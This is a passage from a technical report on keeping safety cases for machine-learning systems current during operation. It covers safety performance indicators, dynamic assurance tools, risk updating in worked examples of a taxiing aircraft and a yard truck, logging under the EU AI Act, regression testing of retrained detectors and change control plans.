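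Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that lagging SPIs alone do not satisfy UL 4600. The standard also strongly recommends comparing the predictions from leading SPIs with the later results from lagging ones. If late detections on the yard truck doubled for a year but near misses did not, the engineers would have reason to doubt that late detections predict accidents.

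Many SPIs are useless for controlling a single vehicle. If the safety case allows one incident of a certain kind per 100 million kilometres, a single such incident does not necessarily show that the safety case is wrong. Analysts have to look at the whole fleet's record to see whether the incident is within the allowed rate or part of a trend.

An SPI can also stay within its threshold while its claim is false. For instance, the comparison between scanner and detector does not count a person whom both have missed. Large safety cases also contain too many claims for each to have an SPI. Ratiu and colleagues, some of whom work for Volkswagen companies, therefore propose meta-SPIs, which monitor the SPIs. One detects accidents that occur without a prior violation of any lower-level SPI, so it would reveal a poor set of SPIs only after an accident. Another detects violations near the top of the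 argument with none below, which could expose the same weakness after a near miss.

In *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025) derive SPIs from possible objections to each claim, much as Hawkins and Ryan Conmy derive monitors. They demonstrate the method on a driving function for construction zones.

### Automatic updates and human decisions

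A dynamic assurance case uses live data to keep some of its contents up to date. *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, by Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) of NASA's Ames Research Center, separates a dynamic part from a static one. The dynamic part contains the indicators and the measurements behind them, which change constantly. The static part contains the argument and the model of how safeguards prevent accidents, but the paper proposes that operating data should prompt changes to this part too. In traditional assurance, as the paper describes it, an argument that needs changing after the system has entered service was invalid from the start. That seems too strict, because the argument for a yard truck could be sound until someone stacks containers beside a crossing.

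Their tool, AdvoCATE, lets an author attach a condition to an item of evidence, for example that a sensor signal has arrived in each of the last three time steps, or that an anomaly score is below 20. The tool colours the evidence green, orange or red as data arrive and passes the colours up the argument. A goal is green only if all its sub-goals are green. Under a strict rule, one red sub-goal makes the goal red, while under a permissive rule it does so only if none of the other sub-goals is green. The permissive rules, as Denney and colleagues list them, give no colour to a goal with one green and one red sub-goal, so an engineer would have to decide how to handle that case.

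During a journey, software can forecast the chance that a vehicle will leave its permitted path and trigger an emergency action. Between journeys, it can recalculate how well each safeguard works and how likely an accident is. Under one rule from Denney and colleagues, the estimated probability of an event stays the same unless the event happens more often than expected. If a sensor is expected to fail on 5 per cent of journeys, the estimate rises only after a sixth failure in 100 journeys. The rule prevents needless updates, but it can only raise an estimate, so chance alone will push the estimate upwards over many periods.

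A computer can work out whether the estimated accident risk is still below the target, but people have to decide how to respond. If the risk has risen but is still below the target, they can improve a weak safeguard, set different targets for the safeguards, or accept the increase. If it exceeds the target, Denney and colleagues advise them to stop operating the system and reconsider its design.

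People also have to work out how a change affects the argument. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a shift in the input data that causes no immediate danger but invalidates the data used to set a monitor's threshold. New floodlights in the yard could invalidate the data used to set the monitor's brightness limits in this way, even if the detector still found everyone. By contrast, a replacement part that meets its interface specification may need only a local review. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) cites research on programs that modify an argument after detecting a hazard, but finds that existing methods do not directly automate rebuilding the argument.

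### An aircraft that taxis by camera

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, show how operating data can change an estimate of risk. Their example is an aircraft that taxis along a runway by itself. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance and angle from the centre line, and a conventional controller steers. The aircraft moves at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in poor visibility and without a crosswind. All the numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real aircraft.

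Denney and Pai use a bow tie diagram, which has causes on the left, a hazard in the middle and accidents on the right. Safeguards, called barriers, are shown between them.

- **Causes:** The controller malfunctions, or the centre-line markings are hidden.
- **Hazard:** The aircraft strays farther from the centre line than permitted.
- **Accident:** The aircraft runs off the side of the runway.
- **Barriers before the hazard:** Runtime monitoring, a backup controller, redundancy, and perception failover, which disengages the neural network when the aircraft's position is wrong.
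- **Barrier after the hazard:** Emergency braking.

A barrier's integrity is the probability that it works when needed. In 32 flight tests, perception failover fails eight times, so its integrity before the aircraft enters service is

24 / 32 = 0.75

Denney and Pai give this barrier an SPI of at most two failures in ten taxi operations. An SPI in their framework has a metric, a threshold and an exposure, which is the period or number of events that the count covers.

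The airport then wants aircraft to clear the runway sooner. The operator lets the neural network steer for longer before disengaging it. Over the next ten operations, the barrier fails four times by the original standard. Denney and Pai insist on keeping that standard, because a metric that changed along with the practice would hide the failures. Beta-binomial updating simply adds the new results to the old ones:

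(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 30 / 42 = 0.714

The four failures also suggest that the markings were hidden on four of the ten occasions. Earlier data put the chance of hidden markings at 10 in 200, or 5 per cent. It now becomes 14 in 210, or 6.7 per cent. With both changes, the estimated chance of running off the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000 taxi operations. Denney and Pai express this as a risk ratio:

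risk ratio = current estimate / approved baseline = 2.386 / 1.5998 = 1.49

The risk is about 50% higher, but it is still rated "low" because each category covers a wide range of probabilities. Someone who looked only at the category would conclude that the new practice was harmless.

Next, the operator lets the aircraft stray farther from the centre line, so emergency braking starts later. Denney and Pai assume that braking integrity is then about 0.96.

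| Practice | Chance of running off the runway, per operation | Risk ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As approved | 0.000016 | 1 | Low risk |
| Neural network disengaged later | 0.000024 | 1.49 | Low risk |
| Braking also starts later | 0.00024 | 15 | Target exceeded |

The risk is now fifteen times the approved level, but the chance of completing 1,000 operations without leaving the runway is still 79 per cent. Staff could easily take a record without accidents as proof that the changes were safe.

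This is practical drift, a gradual departure from the approved level of risk through everyday trade-offs between safety and performance. Nobody in the example intends to weaken the safety case, but each change saves time, nothing bad happens, and the new practice becomes normal. Denney and Pai compare it with driving at the speed of the surrounding traffic when everyone exceeds the limit. The people who assessed the Nimrod were similarly reassured by 30 years of successful flying. To detect practical drift early, Denney and Pai suggest calculating the risk ratio regularly and fitting a line to the results. A rising line would show that risk is increasing even while the category stays the same.

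The example also shows how easily a small sample can mislead. If the barrier worked exactly as well as in the flight tests, 22 per cent of samples of ten would still contain four or more failures, and 47 per cent would contain three or more, which violates the SPI. Operators would waste a lot of effort if they investigated every violation, but they would miss a real decline if they learned to ignore them.

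The relaxed barrier also accounts for only a small part of the 1.49. Its chance of failing rose from 25 to 28.6 per cent, a factor of 1.14, while the estimated chance of hidden markings rose by a factor of 1.33. Denney and Pai distinguish practical drift, which arises within the system, from changes in its environment, and by that distinction most of the first increase is environmental.

The two updates are also hard to reconcile. If the markings were hidden on only four occasions, the barrier was needed four times and failed every time, which would lower its integrity to 24 / 36, or 0.667. The published figure counts the other six operations as successes. Anyone using the method in practice would have to record how often the barrier was needed as well as how often the aircraft taxied.

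Denney and Pai's prototype in AdvoCATE imports live data, recalculates the indicators and shows each one in green or red beside the claim or barrier it belongs to. A dashboard ranks the hazards by risk and the barriers by integrity. The prototype passes on only the average for each probability, so an integrity estimate based on ten operations looks as certain as one based on ten thousand. Denney and Pai plan to add the uncertainty.

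### Slow gains and immediate penalties

Averaging new results with old ones can make an estimate slow to react. After 2,000 successful trials, three failures in the next ten hardly change the average. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose a rule that raises confidence in a claim slowly while its SPI stays within the threshold and lowers it immediately after a violation.

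Herd and Heinemann's example is a neural network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66 per cent. In subjective logic, the calculus that CUBICS also uses, these results give the claim about the detector's performance a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then increase the uncertainty by hand because they cannot be sure how good the test data are.

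While the car drives, the monitor updates the claim as follows:

1. It takes ten camera frames and counts a frame as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance.
2. It turns the number of good frames r and violations s into an opinion, in which disbelief is s / (r + s + 2).
3. It combines this opinion with the existing one, which is equivalent to adding up the evidence.
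4. It then moves part of the claim's belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief from step 2.

Suppose three frames in a window of ten are violations, ignoring the uncertainty added by hand. Ordinary updating would lower the belief only from 95.6 to 95.5 per cent. The disbelief in step 2 is 3 / 12, or 25 per cent. If the penalty moves exactly that share of the belief, the belief drops to 72 per cent. Returning to the old level would then take about 1,300 ten-frame windows without a violation, or 22 minutes at ten frames a second.

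Herd and Heinemann tested the rule in a driving simulator. In one scene the detector misjudged several cones, probably because some hid others from view. Belief in the claim fell, then slowly recovered, ending lower but with less uncertainty than at the start. In a drive without violations, belief grew steadily. After a short drive at night, much of the uncertainty remained because there was too little evidence. The results confirm that the rule behaves as designed, but not that it warns of danger earlier than other methods, because the tests included no comparison.

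The rule responds quickly, but the belief after a penalty is no longer the expected success rate given the evidence, as a beta-binomial estimate is. This is because each violation counts twice, once as evidence and again as a penalty. The result also depends on the length of the window. For example, suppose three violations occur in the first ten of 100 frames. Belief ends at about 73 per cent with windows of ten frames, but at 93 per cent with a single window of 100 frames, because the penalty is then only 3 / 102. Ordinary updating gives 95.6 per cent in both cases. Engineers who want a rapid response could instead use a CUSUM chart or a martingale, which have a known rate of false alarms.

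The choice of SPI causes a further problem. A frame counts as good even if the detector misses 40 per cent of the cones in it, so confidence could keep rising in a detector far worse than the one in the tests. In the published procedure, a frame with no cones also counts as good, so an hour on a road without cones would increase confidence that the detector finds them. A stricter threshold and a rule that skips frames without cones would easily fix both faults. It is harder to replace the exact cone positions that the simulator provides, because a car on the road does not have them.

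Herd and Heinemann suggest that fleet operators could act only when disbelief stays above a limit for a minimum period, so that they do not keep reversing their decisions. They also want leading and lagging SPIs to support separate claims. Violations of leading SPIs would bring immediate penalties. Lagging SPIs, such as accident rates, would update confidence as evidence accumulates, with an immediate penalty only if a scheduled check failed.

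### The dispute over numerical confidence

Barrier integrity is estimated by counting successes and failures, but confidence in a claim such as "the list of hazards is complete" depends on an assessor's judgement. Many researchers have nevertheless proposed formulas that combine confidence in the lower claims of an argument into one number for the top claim. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 of these methods in 2016 and constructed examples in which the methods gave absurd results.

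Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, restate the main examples. In one, a claim rests on 20 sub-claims, 19 almost certainly true and one almost certainly false. Several methods still give high confidence in the claim. For instance, the plain average of 19 values of 95 per cent and one of 5 per cent is 90.5 per cent, even though the weak sub-claim might concern the brakes.

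In another example, two sub-claims have confidence of 95 and 50 per cent, an average of 72.5 per cent. If the author splits the stronger one into ten smaller claims, each at 95 per cent, the average rises to 90.9 per cent without any new evidence.

A method by Zhao and colleagues gave 89.5 per cent confidence that a system was safe, given 85 per cent confidence that its list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the list to 0.01 per cent, the method still gave 86.4 per cent confidence that the system was safe.

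Bloomfield and Rushby answer that a number should be the last step in an assessment. Reviewers first look for objections and check that the argument is logically sound. They estimate confidence only once they have judged every claim to be true, which would exclude the false sub-claim and the worthless hazard list. The calculation then depends on how the sub-claims relate to each other:

| Relation between sub-claims | Calculation | Example |
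|---|---|---|
| Independent support for the same claim | Multiply the doubts | 95% and 90% leave a doubt of 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5% |
| Separate parts of the problem | Average, weighted by each part's share of the risk | 90%, 95% and 80%, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, give 90.5% |
| Steps that must all succeed | Multiply the confidences | 95% and 90% give 85.5% |

The calculation then multiplies the result by confidence in the reasoning itself, for example confidence that the hazard list is complete. If confidence is 90 per cent in the sub-claims and 85 per cent in the list, confidence in safety is 76.5 per cent. If confidence in the list were 0.01 per cent, confidence in safety would be 0.009 per cent, so the calculation avoids the absurd result even without the earlier review.

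Bloomfield and Rushby call the example of the ten smaller claims contrived, because each would have less evidence behind it and so deserve less confidence. Their own weighting is a better reply, because if the ten claims together cover half the risk, they share half the weight and the average stays at 72.5 per cent.

Relying on review to catch a false sub-claim works less well when the assurance case changes during operation. Suppose a case has 20 equally weighted sub-claims, each starting at 95 per cent confidence, and new data then reduce one of them to 5 per cent. A program that updates the weighted average every night would still report 90.5 per cent, and the review that should have caught the false claim would have taken place months earlier. An operator would need a rule that any violation of a safety performance indicator (SPI) suspends the calculation until someone has reviewed the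 argument again.

Some of the inputs also remain guesses. Multiplying the doubts assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent. If two sub-claims each have 49 per cent confidence, this formula gives 74 per cent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49 per cent, if they remove the same doubts, to 98 per cent, if they remove entirely different ones. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes.

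Verbal and numerical estimates of likelihood have both misled decision-makers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, engineers had serious doubts about the rubber seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that made the risk look too small. Practitioners tend to be cautious about numbers. In interviews by Diemert, Shortt and Weber, which Bloomfield and Rushby cite, some doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number".

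*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, developed largely at the certification company DNV, that labels each claim true, false or uncertain instead of assigning it a number. An assessor may choose true or false only if the evidence points clearly in one direction, its interpretation is uncontroversial, and its source and methods are trustworthy. A conclusion takes the value of its sub-claims if the reasoning that connects them to it is justified. Otherwise, the conclusion is uncertain.

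They apply this to a model that finds cracks in photographs. The main claim is that the model performs as well as an expert who inspects the structure in person. In tests, it finds about as many cracks as experts looking at the same pictures. But experts might find more cracks on site than in pictures, and nobody has evidence either way. The main claim is therefore uncertain despite the good test results, and an average could easily have hidden this.

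The method is strict, because one uncertain claim can make the top claim uncertain and the method does not rank doubts by importance. Hafver and colleagues accept this because they think an argument with unresolved doubts should go back for more work. An assessor may treat an uncertain claim as an assumption if someone can enforce it or reliably detect when it fails. On the yard truck, an SPI for stopping distance could reliably detect when the claim about the brakes fails. The researchers have not yet tested the method on real cases.

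Diemert's mixed method, Certus, lets assessors express belief in phrases such as "very high belief". Software translates these phrases into overlapping ranges and combines them. The level of belief can depend on whether a piece of evidence exists and on the current value of an SPI. Diemert evaluated Certus with analyses and a case study, so its value in everyday operation is still unknown.

### Use in industry

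Documented industrial experience is mainly with writing safety cases, and much less with updating them from live data. The best-developed tool is AdvoCATE, which Denney and Pai (2018), in *Tool support for assurance case development*, report that they and their colleagues have used to develop assurance cases in real projects for unmanned aircraft. Its extension to operations appears in NASA's *TC4 ARC Accomplishments* as part of a research project.

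Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, write that practical applications of dynamic safety cases "remain scarce". They study collaborative robots, or cobots, which work beside people without a fence between them. Cobots are a promising place to start because standards already describe safeguards for them, such as limits on force and speed. The researchers derive SPIs from these standards and create reusable argument patterns. They examine how easy it is to monitor, assess and update the safety case for each kind of safeguard, including those for when a worker guides the robot by hand. They also propose a digital twin, a computer model that runs alongside the robot, to cover situations that measurements alone would miss.

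*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes SMIRK, an automotive system by Borg and colleagues that combines a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation with an out-of-distribution monitor. The review also cites work on software pipelines in which operating data can trigger new evidence and a new safety evaluation. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators (SPIs), but Ratiu and colleagues note that the difficulties of using them on a large scale have received little study.

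Castillo-Effen and Traub (2026) report in *Transitioning Assurance Case Technology to Production* that Lockheed Martin has begun to introduce ArcCert, a tool that automates much of the tedious collection of evidence for software certification. It is used from the beginning of a project. ArcCert reduces the work of preparing a safety case, but it supports approval before release rather than updates in service.

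## Recording decisions and controlling model changes

Operating data can correct an assurance case only if engineers can connect an event with the model that was running, the tests that supported that model and the claim now in doubt. They call these connections traceability and use them in two directions. Before release they work down from a hazard. One invented chain for the yard truck looks like this:

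- **Hazard H3:** The truck hits a person on foot.
- **Requirement R12:** The detector reports at least 999 in 1,000 people from 8 metres or more, including at dusk.
- **Dataset D7:** 60,000 labelled pictures, 900 of them from dusk.
- **Model 4.2:** The detector trained on D7, with a record of the training settings and software.
- **Test T31:** The results of model 4.2 on pictures kept apart from D7.

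If someone discovers that a contractor mislabelled part of D7, they can follow the chain to every model trained on it, the tests of those models and the requirements those tests supported.

When a system is in service, investigators trace a single decision back to its inputs, the model, the model's settings, the state of the monitors and any human action behind it. The model version links this chain to the development chain, so investigators can trace an event in the yard to the model's tests and training data.

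### A truck that brakes late

Suppose truck 7 is approaching a crossing at dusk when a worker steps out from behind some containers 8 metres ahead and stands still. The truck stops half a metre away. Its records, gathered from several computers, contain the following:

| Field | Recorded value | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Times | Scanner echo at 17:42:08.0, person reported at 09.5, brake command at 09.6, brakes act at 10.0, standstill at 11.4 | Which part of the system was late? |
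| Clock status | All computers within 5 milliseconds | Is the order of events reliable? |
| Conditions | Crossing B, 10 km/h, dusk, dry surface | Was the truck inside its ODD? |
| Pictures | Every picture from 08.0 to 11.4 | Was the worker visible to the camera? |
| Model | Detector 4.2 | Which tests and training data apply? |
| Settings | Report a person at a score of 0.70 or more | Would another threshold have helped? |
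| Scores for the worker | 0.41 at 08.0, 0.60 at 08.9, 0.74 at 09.5 | Did the model miss the worker or score them too low? |
| Monitor state | Image checks passed, scanner obstacle unconfirmed, 20 scans required | Why did the monitor not brake? |
| Human action | Technician raised the required scans from 3 to 20 on 2 September | Who changed the safeguard, and when? |

The brakes worked as designed. They acted half a second after the detector reported the worker, and the truck stopped within the expected 3.3 metres. But the detector only reported the worker 1.5 seconds after they came into view, and the truck travelled 4.2 metres in that time.

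The scanner should have made up for this delay. It ran at ten scans a second, and if the monitor had still needed only the original three scans to confirm an obstacle, the truck would have stopped about 4 metres from the worker. With 20 scans required, the monitor would not have confirmed the obstacle until 09.9. If the detector had reported nothing, the truck would have hit the worker at more than 5 km/h.

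A log of only the reported detections would be empty for the first 1.5 seconds. Investigators could not tell whether the model had scored the worker at 0.41, in which case a lower threshold might help, or had found nothing. The recorded position is also useful because the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires the instructions for an autonomous vehicle to specify its intended travel, working areas and danger zones.

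The record does not show why the technician changed the setting or who approved the change. A work order stating the reason and the approver's name would supply this information. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are insufficient because many serious failures arise from unclear roles, delegation and oversight. The appliedAI Institute also recommends logging user changes and violations of performance targets.

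### Clocks, tampering and storage

Clock errors can mislead an investigation. If the brake computer's clock were 0.3 seconds ahead, the log would show the brakes acting 0.7 seconds after the command instead of 0.4, and investigators might blame the brakes. If it were 0.5 seconds behind, the brakes would appear to act before the command. A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by 1.7 seconds a day, so the truck's computers have to synchronise regularly with one reference and record the remaining difference. A sequence number on each entry preserves the order when a computer corrects its clock.

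To make tampering visible, software can calculate a short fingerprint, or hash, of each entry together with the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone later changes "20 scans" to "3 scans", that entry's fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. The same person could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the truck should regularly send its latest one to an outside organisation, such as an insurer. The chain does not protect against a sensor recording the wrong value. Machinery makers may soon have a standard for this work. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists logging and evidence collection among the uses of a European draft standard on protecting machines against corruption.

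Storage limits what a fleet can keep. Suppose fifty trucks work 16 hours a day for 150 days, roughly six months. Each truck takes ten 200-kilobyte pictures and writes ten one-kilobyte log entries every second.

| What the fleet keeps | Storage needed |
|---|---|
| Every picture | 864 terabytes |
| Log entries without pictures | 4.3 terabytes |
| Pictures from 40 seconds around each event, at 5 events per 100 hours | 0.5 terabytes |

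Event-triggered recording requires the least storage. The truck keeps the last 30 seconds of images in memory, continually overwriting older ones. When something triggers a recording, the truck saves those 30 seconds and the next ten. Triggers can include a software error, an unusual input, a monitor alarm or a person pressing a button.

If the detector and the scanner both miss a worker and the truck passes close by, nothing triggers a recording. Saving some pictures at random gives analysts a chance of finding such cases. They also need the random pictures to estimate failure rates, because event recordings mostly show difficult moments.

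The pictures also show identifiable workers, and a manager could use them to check how long their breaks last. Blurring faces protects the workers but alters the input, so a later test on the blurred picture may produce a different score. An operator could keep encrypted originals for a limited time, open them only to investigate an event, and keep the scores and blurred pictures for longer.

### Why replay may give a different answer

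To investigate the late report, engineers can load detector 4.2 on an office computer and run the stored pictures through it again. A frozen detector should repeat its answers, but there are several reasons why it may not:

- Compression may have removed detail that was present in the original picture.
- Software that follows people from picture to picture depends on what it calculated earlier, which the recording may not contain.
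- The truck's computer may have been overloaded and skipped a picture that the office computer processes.
- Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. With the usual precision of about 16 digits, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1.

Graphics processors carry out many additions in parallel, and the order of those additions can vary between runs or machines. The effect on a detector's score is usually tiny, but if the reporting threshold is 0.7, a change from 0.6999999 to 0.7000001 is enough to produce a report.

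The log must therefore include the original scores, so that engineers can check the replay against them. If the two agree closely, the engineers can rely on the replay to answer "what if" questions. With a threshold of 0.60, for example, the detector would have reported the worker at 08.9 and the truck would have stopped about 2.2 metres away. The engineers would also have to replay ordinary driving to find out how many needless stops the lower threshold would cause. They would need a simulator for any question in which the truck takes a different path.

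### What explanation methods add

Replay reproduces a score but does not explain it. A common way to explain a score is with a heat map, which colours the parts of a picture that most influenced the model's output. If the heat map for the picture at 08.0 highlights a dark container behind the worker, the engineers might conclude that the worker's dark jacket blended into it.

That is a reasonable guess, and they might not have thought of it without the heat map. To test it, they have to change only the supposed cause, for example by replacing the container in the picture with a pale wall. If the score rises from 0.41 to 0.80, the background probably contributed. If it stays at 0.41, the explanation was wrong.

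Editing the image can itself change the model's score, so the engineers should also paste in an equally dark container, which should leave the score unchanged. Better still, they could photograph someone in the same jacket in front of both backgrounds at dusk. They should also check the heat map by replacing the model's weights with random numbers. If the map still looks much the same, it reflects the picture's outlines and not what the model learned.

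Even a proven explanation of the score would account for only part of the near miss. The truck would have stopped in time if the technician had not changed the scanner setting, and a heat map of the detector could not show that.

### The AI Act and ISO/IEC 24970

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this record-keeping compulsory for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale and oversee its operation.

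Article 19 requires the provider, which supplies the system, to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. Article 26 requires the deployer, which uses the system, to monitor its operation and also keep logs for at least six months. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished company guide, gives the same period but presents a list of mandatory fields as if it applied to every high-risk system. Article 12 prescribes those fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and not for a person detector on a truck.

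Six months of records is short for a safety investigation. For example, an analyst checking whether the detector performs worse this winter than last needs records from at least a year ago.

These duties will apply indirectly to a yard truck sold as machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed machinery from the products fully subject to the Act's high-risk rules. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to machinery law, reflecting Articles 12 and 19 among others, but not Article 26. The duty to keep logs may therefore bind the truck's maker more clearly than the company that runs the yard.

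Articles 12 and 19 leave the technical details to standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI logging. It describes a typical entry as a time, a source, an event code, the data and a severity level. Developers must justify which events they record and how precise their timestamps are, and specify what happens when the log's memory is full. The choice of events depends on a risk assessment, so two makers of similar trucks could follow the standard and still record different events. According to the draft, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running.

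Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage, while a related European standard, EN 18229-1, was still at public enquiry, an earlier stage. EN 18229-1 is the one intended to support compliance with the AI Act, and it refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for help with logging, according to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*. A listing for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 gives a publication date of June 2027.

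### Better on average, worse for some

Suppose the supplier responds to the near miss by retraining the detector with more pictures taken at dusk. It tests the old model (4.2) and the new one (4.3) on the same 10,000 people.

| People in the test | Number | Found by 4.2 | Found by 4.3 | Found by 4.2 but missed by 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing or walking | 9,800 | 9,330 | 9,460 | 45 |
| Crouching | 200 | 170 | 140 | 35 |
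| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,600 | 80 |

The new model finds 96 per cent of people instead of 95, but only 70 per cent of those who crouch, down from 85. This loss does not show in the average because crouching people make up only 2 per cent of the test.

A regression test checks for such losses by comparing the models case by case. Among the crouching people, model 4.3 missed 35 that 4.2 had found and found five that 4.2 had missed. If the models were equally good at finding crouching people, each of these 40 changes would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and the chance of five or fewer gains would be less than one in a million. With only 20 crouching people in the test, the team might have seen three losses and no gains, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

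Teams can also keep a set of cases that every new model must pass, including past accidents and near misses. The pictures from crossing B belong in this set. But if the supplier also trains on those pictures, the model may have memorised them, so the team needs new pictures of similar scenes for the test. An ordinary test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a team tries twenty retrained models on the same pictures and releases the one with the best score, part of that model's lead will be due to luck.

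Engineers have to review each piece of evidence in the safety case, because good test results for the detector do not show that the rest of the case is sound.

| Evidence | What to do after retraining |
|---|---|
| Brake trials | Keep, if the brakes, loads and speeds are the same |
| Detection tests | Repeat in full on the truck's own computer |
| Score threshold | Set again, because a score of 0.70 may now mean a different chance of error |
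| Box monitor | Rebuild from the new model's features and test again |
| Limits on brightness and edges | Recalculate if the training pictures have changed |
| Processing time | Measure again, because a slower model needs more distance to stop |
| Record of failure-free operation | Start again, with credit for earlier driving only as far as the new model is demonstrably no worse |

### Staged release and rollback

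A staged release limits how many people a bad model can endanger. After a period in shadow mode, model 4.3 might drive one truck with a safety driver, then five trucks, and finally all fifty in the fleet. The engineers should write down the conditions for moving to the next stage, and for stopping, before they see any results.

A small stage will usually reveal only large faults. Suppose each of the five trucks meets 30 people a day, which makes 900 encounters in a six-day week. The truck's safety performance indicator allows 10 late detections in 10,000 encounters. A model with three times that rate would still have a 7 per cent chance of completing the week without a late detection, and a model with twice the rate would have a 17 per cent chance. The choice of trucks also matters, because five that work only by day provide no evidence of how the model performs at dusk.

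If the new model fails, the operator can roll back to the old one. The old model has to return with its own threshold, box monitor and software, since nobody has tested version 4.2 with the settings of 4.3. The switch should happen while the truck is standing still, and the engineers should rehearse it before the release. Rollback does not restore the conditions in which the old model worked well. If the supplier retrained the detector because it made errors under new floodlights, the old version will still make those errors, and the operator may have to keep the trucks out of the floodlit area.

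### Predetermined change control plans

Reviewing every update to an approved model is slow, and waiving review would let a regression through. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers medical device makers an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and the agency approves certain future changes in advance. These changes then need no separate authorisation, as Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

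A plan has three parts, according to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. An invented plan for software that marks possible wrist fractures on X-rays might read as follows:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Planned modifications | Retrain the model on X-rays from more makes of scanner, for the same patients and the same use |
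| Method | Test on 2,000 new X-rays; find at least as many fractures overall, and lose no more than 2 percentage points on any make |
| Impact assessment | Retraining could weaken results on older scanners, so each make has its own limit |

If a retrained model meets both limits, the manufacturer can release it. If it finds more fractures overall but loses 5 points on one older make, the plan does not permit its release. The plan does not cover extending the software to children, so the manufacturer would use the ordinary rules to determine whether that change needs a new application. The guidance includes a flowchart for such decisions, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

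A reviewer should notice that the invented plan tests too few fractures for each make of scanner. If the 2,000 X-rays are split evenly among ten makes and 30 per cent show a fracture, each make has only 60 fractures. A drop of 2 percentage points in the detection rate is then about one more missed fracture, so chance would largely decide whether a model passes. At a detection rate of 90 per cent, the team would need about 900 fractures per make to reduce the standard error of each rate to one percentage point. Because the regulator approves the procedure before anyone knows its results, patients depend on the tests being able to detect a regression.

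The same approach would suit the yard truck. A plan could cover retraining on new pictures from the same yard, with a separate limit for crouching people, but not raising the top speed from 10 to 15 km/h. The AI Act allows for something similar. Its definition of a substantial modification, quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. An unplanned change counts if it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

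### AssuranceOps

A change control plan governs the release of a new model, but someone still has to update the assurance case each time. The certification company DNV proposes to build this work into MLOps (machine learning operations), the automated routines that train, release and monitor models. DNV's *AssuranceOps* argues that MLOps can show how well a model runs but not which safety claims still hold after an update.

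AssuranceOps links each piece of evidence to a claim and reopens the claim whenever the system changes, a problem appears or new evidence arrives. In DNV's example, an autonomous ship uses a camera model to detect obstacles, and the claim that the ship can navigate safely in fog depends on both that model and the navigation system. Retraining the camera model would reopen the part of the argument about vision, while evidence about unaffected parts could stay in use. DNV expects this to avoid much costly recertification.

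On the yard truck, the release of detector 4.3 would mark test report T31 as out of date and reopen requirement R12. Software could then block the release until a new report meets the limits. The literature review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes existing tools that automatically stop an update if it misses a safety threshold or lacks a verifiable origin. Such a tool can check that a report exists and that its numbers are high enough, but it would have passed detector 4.3 if nobody had set a limit for crouching people.

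DNV has a commercial interest in AssuranceOps because it sells assurance services and publishes the recommended practice that AssuranceOps is based on. Its article presents no trial and no measurements of cost or safety. There is also little independent evidence. The literature review of 44 studies found that they rarely connect monitoring, the history of a model, human accountability and compliance evidence in one working loop. Many propose designs or prototypes, but fewer test them in realistic operation.

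## What human supervisors can and cannot do

Many of the safeguards around a learned model rely on a person. An engineer investigates the drift alarm, and a safety driver sits in the truck during the first stage of a release. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence its operation or effects. The time available largely determines what that person can achieve.

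### Approving, supervising and reviewing

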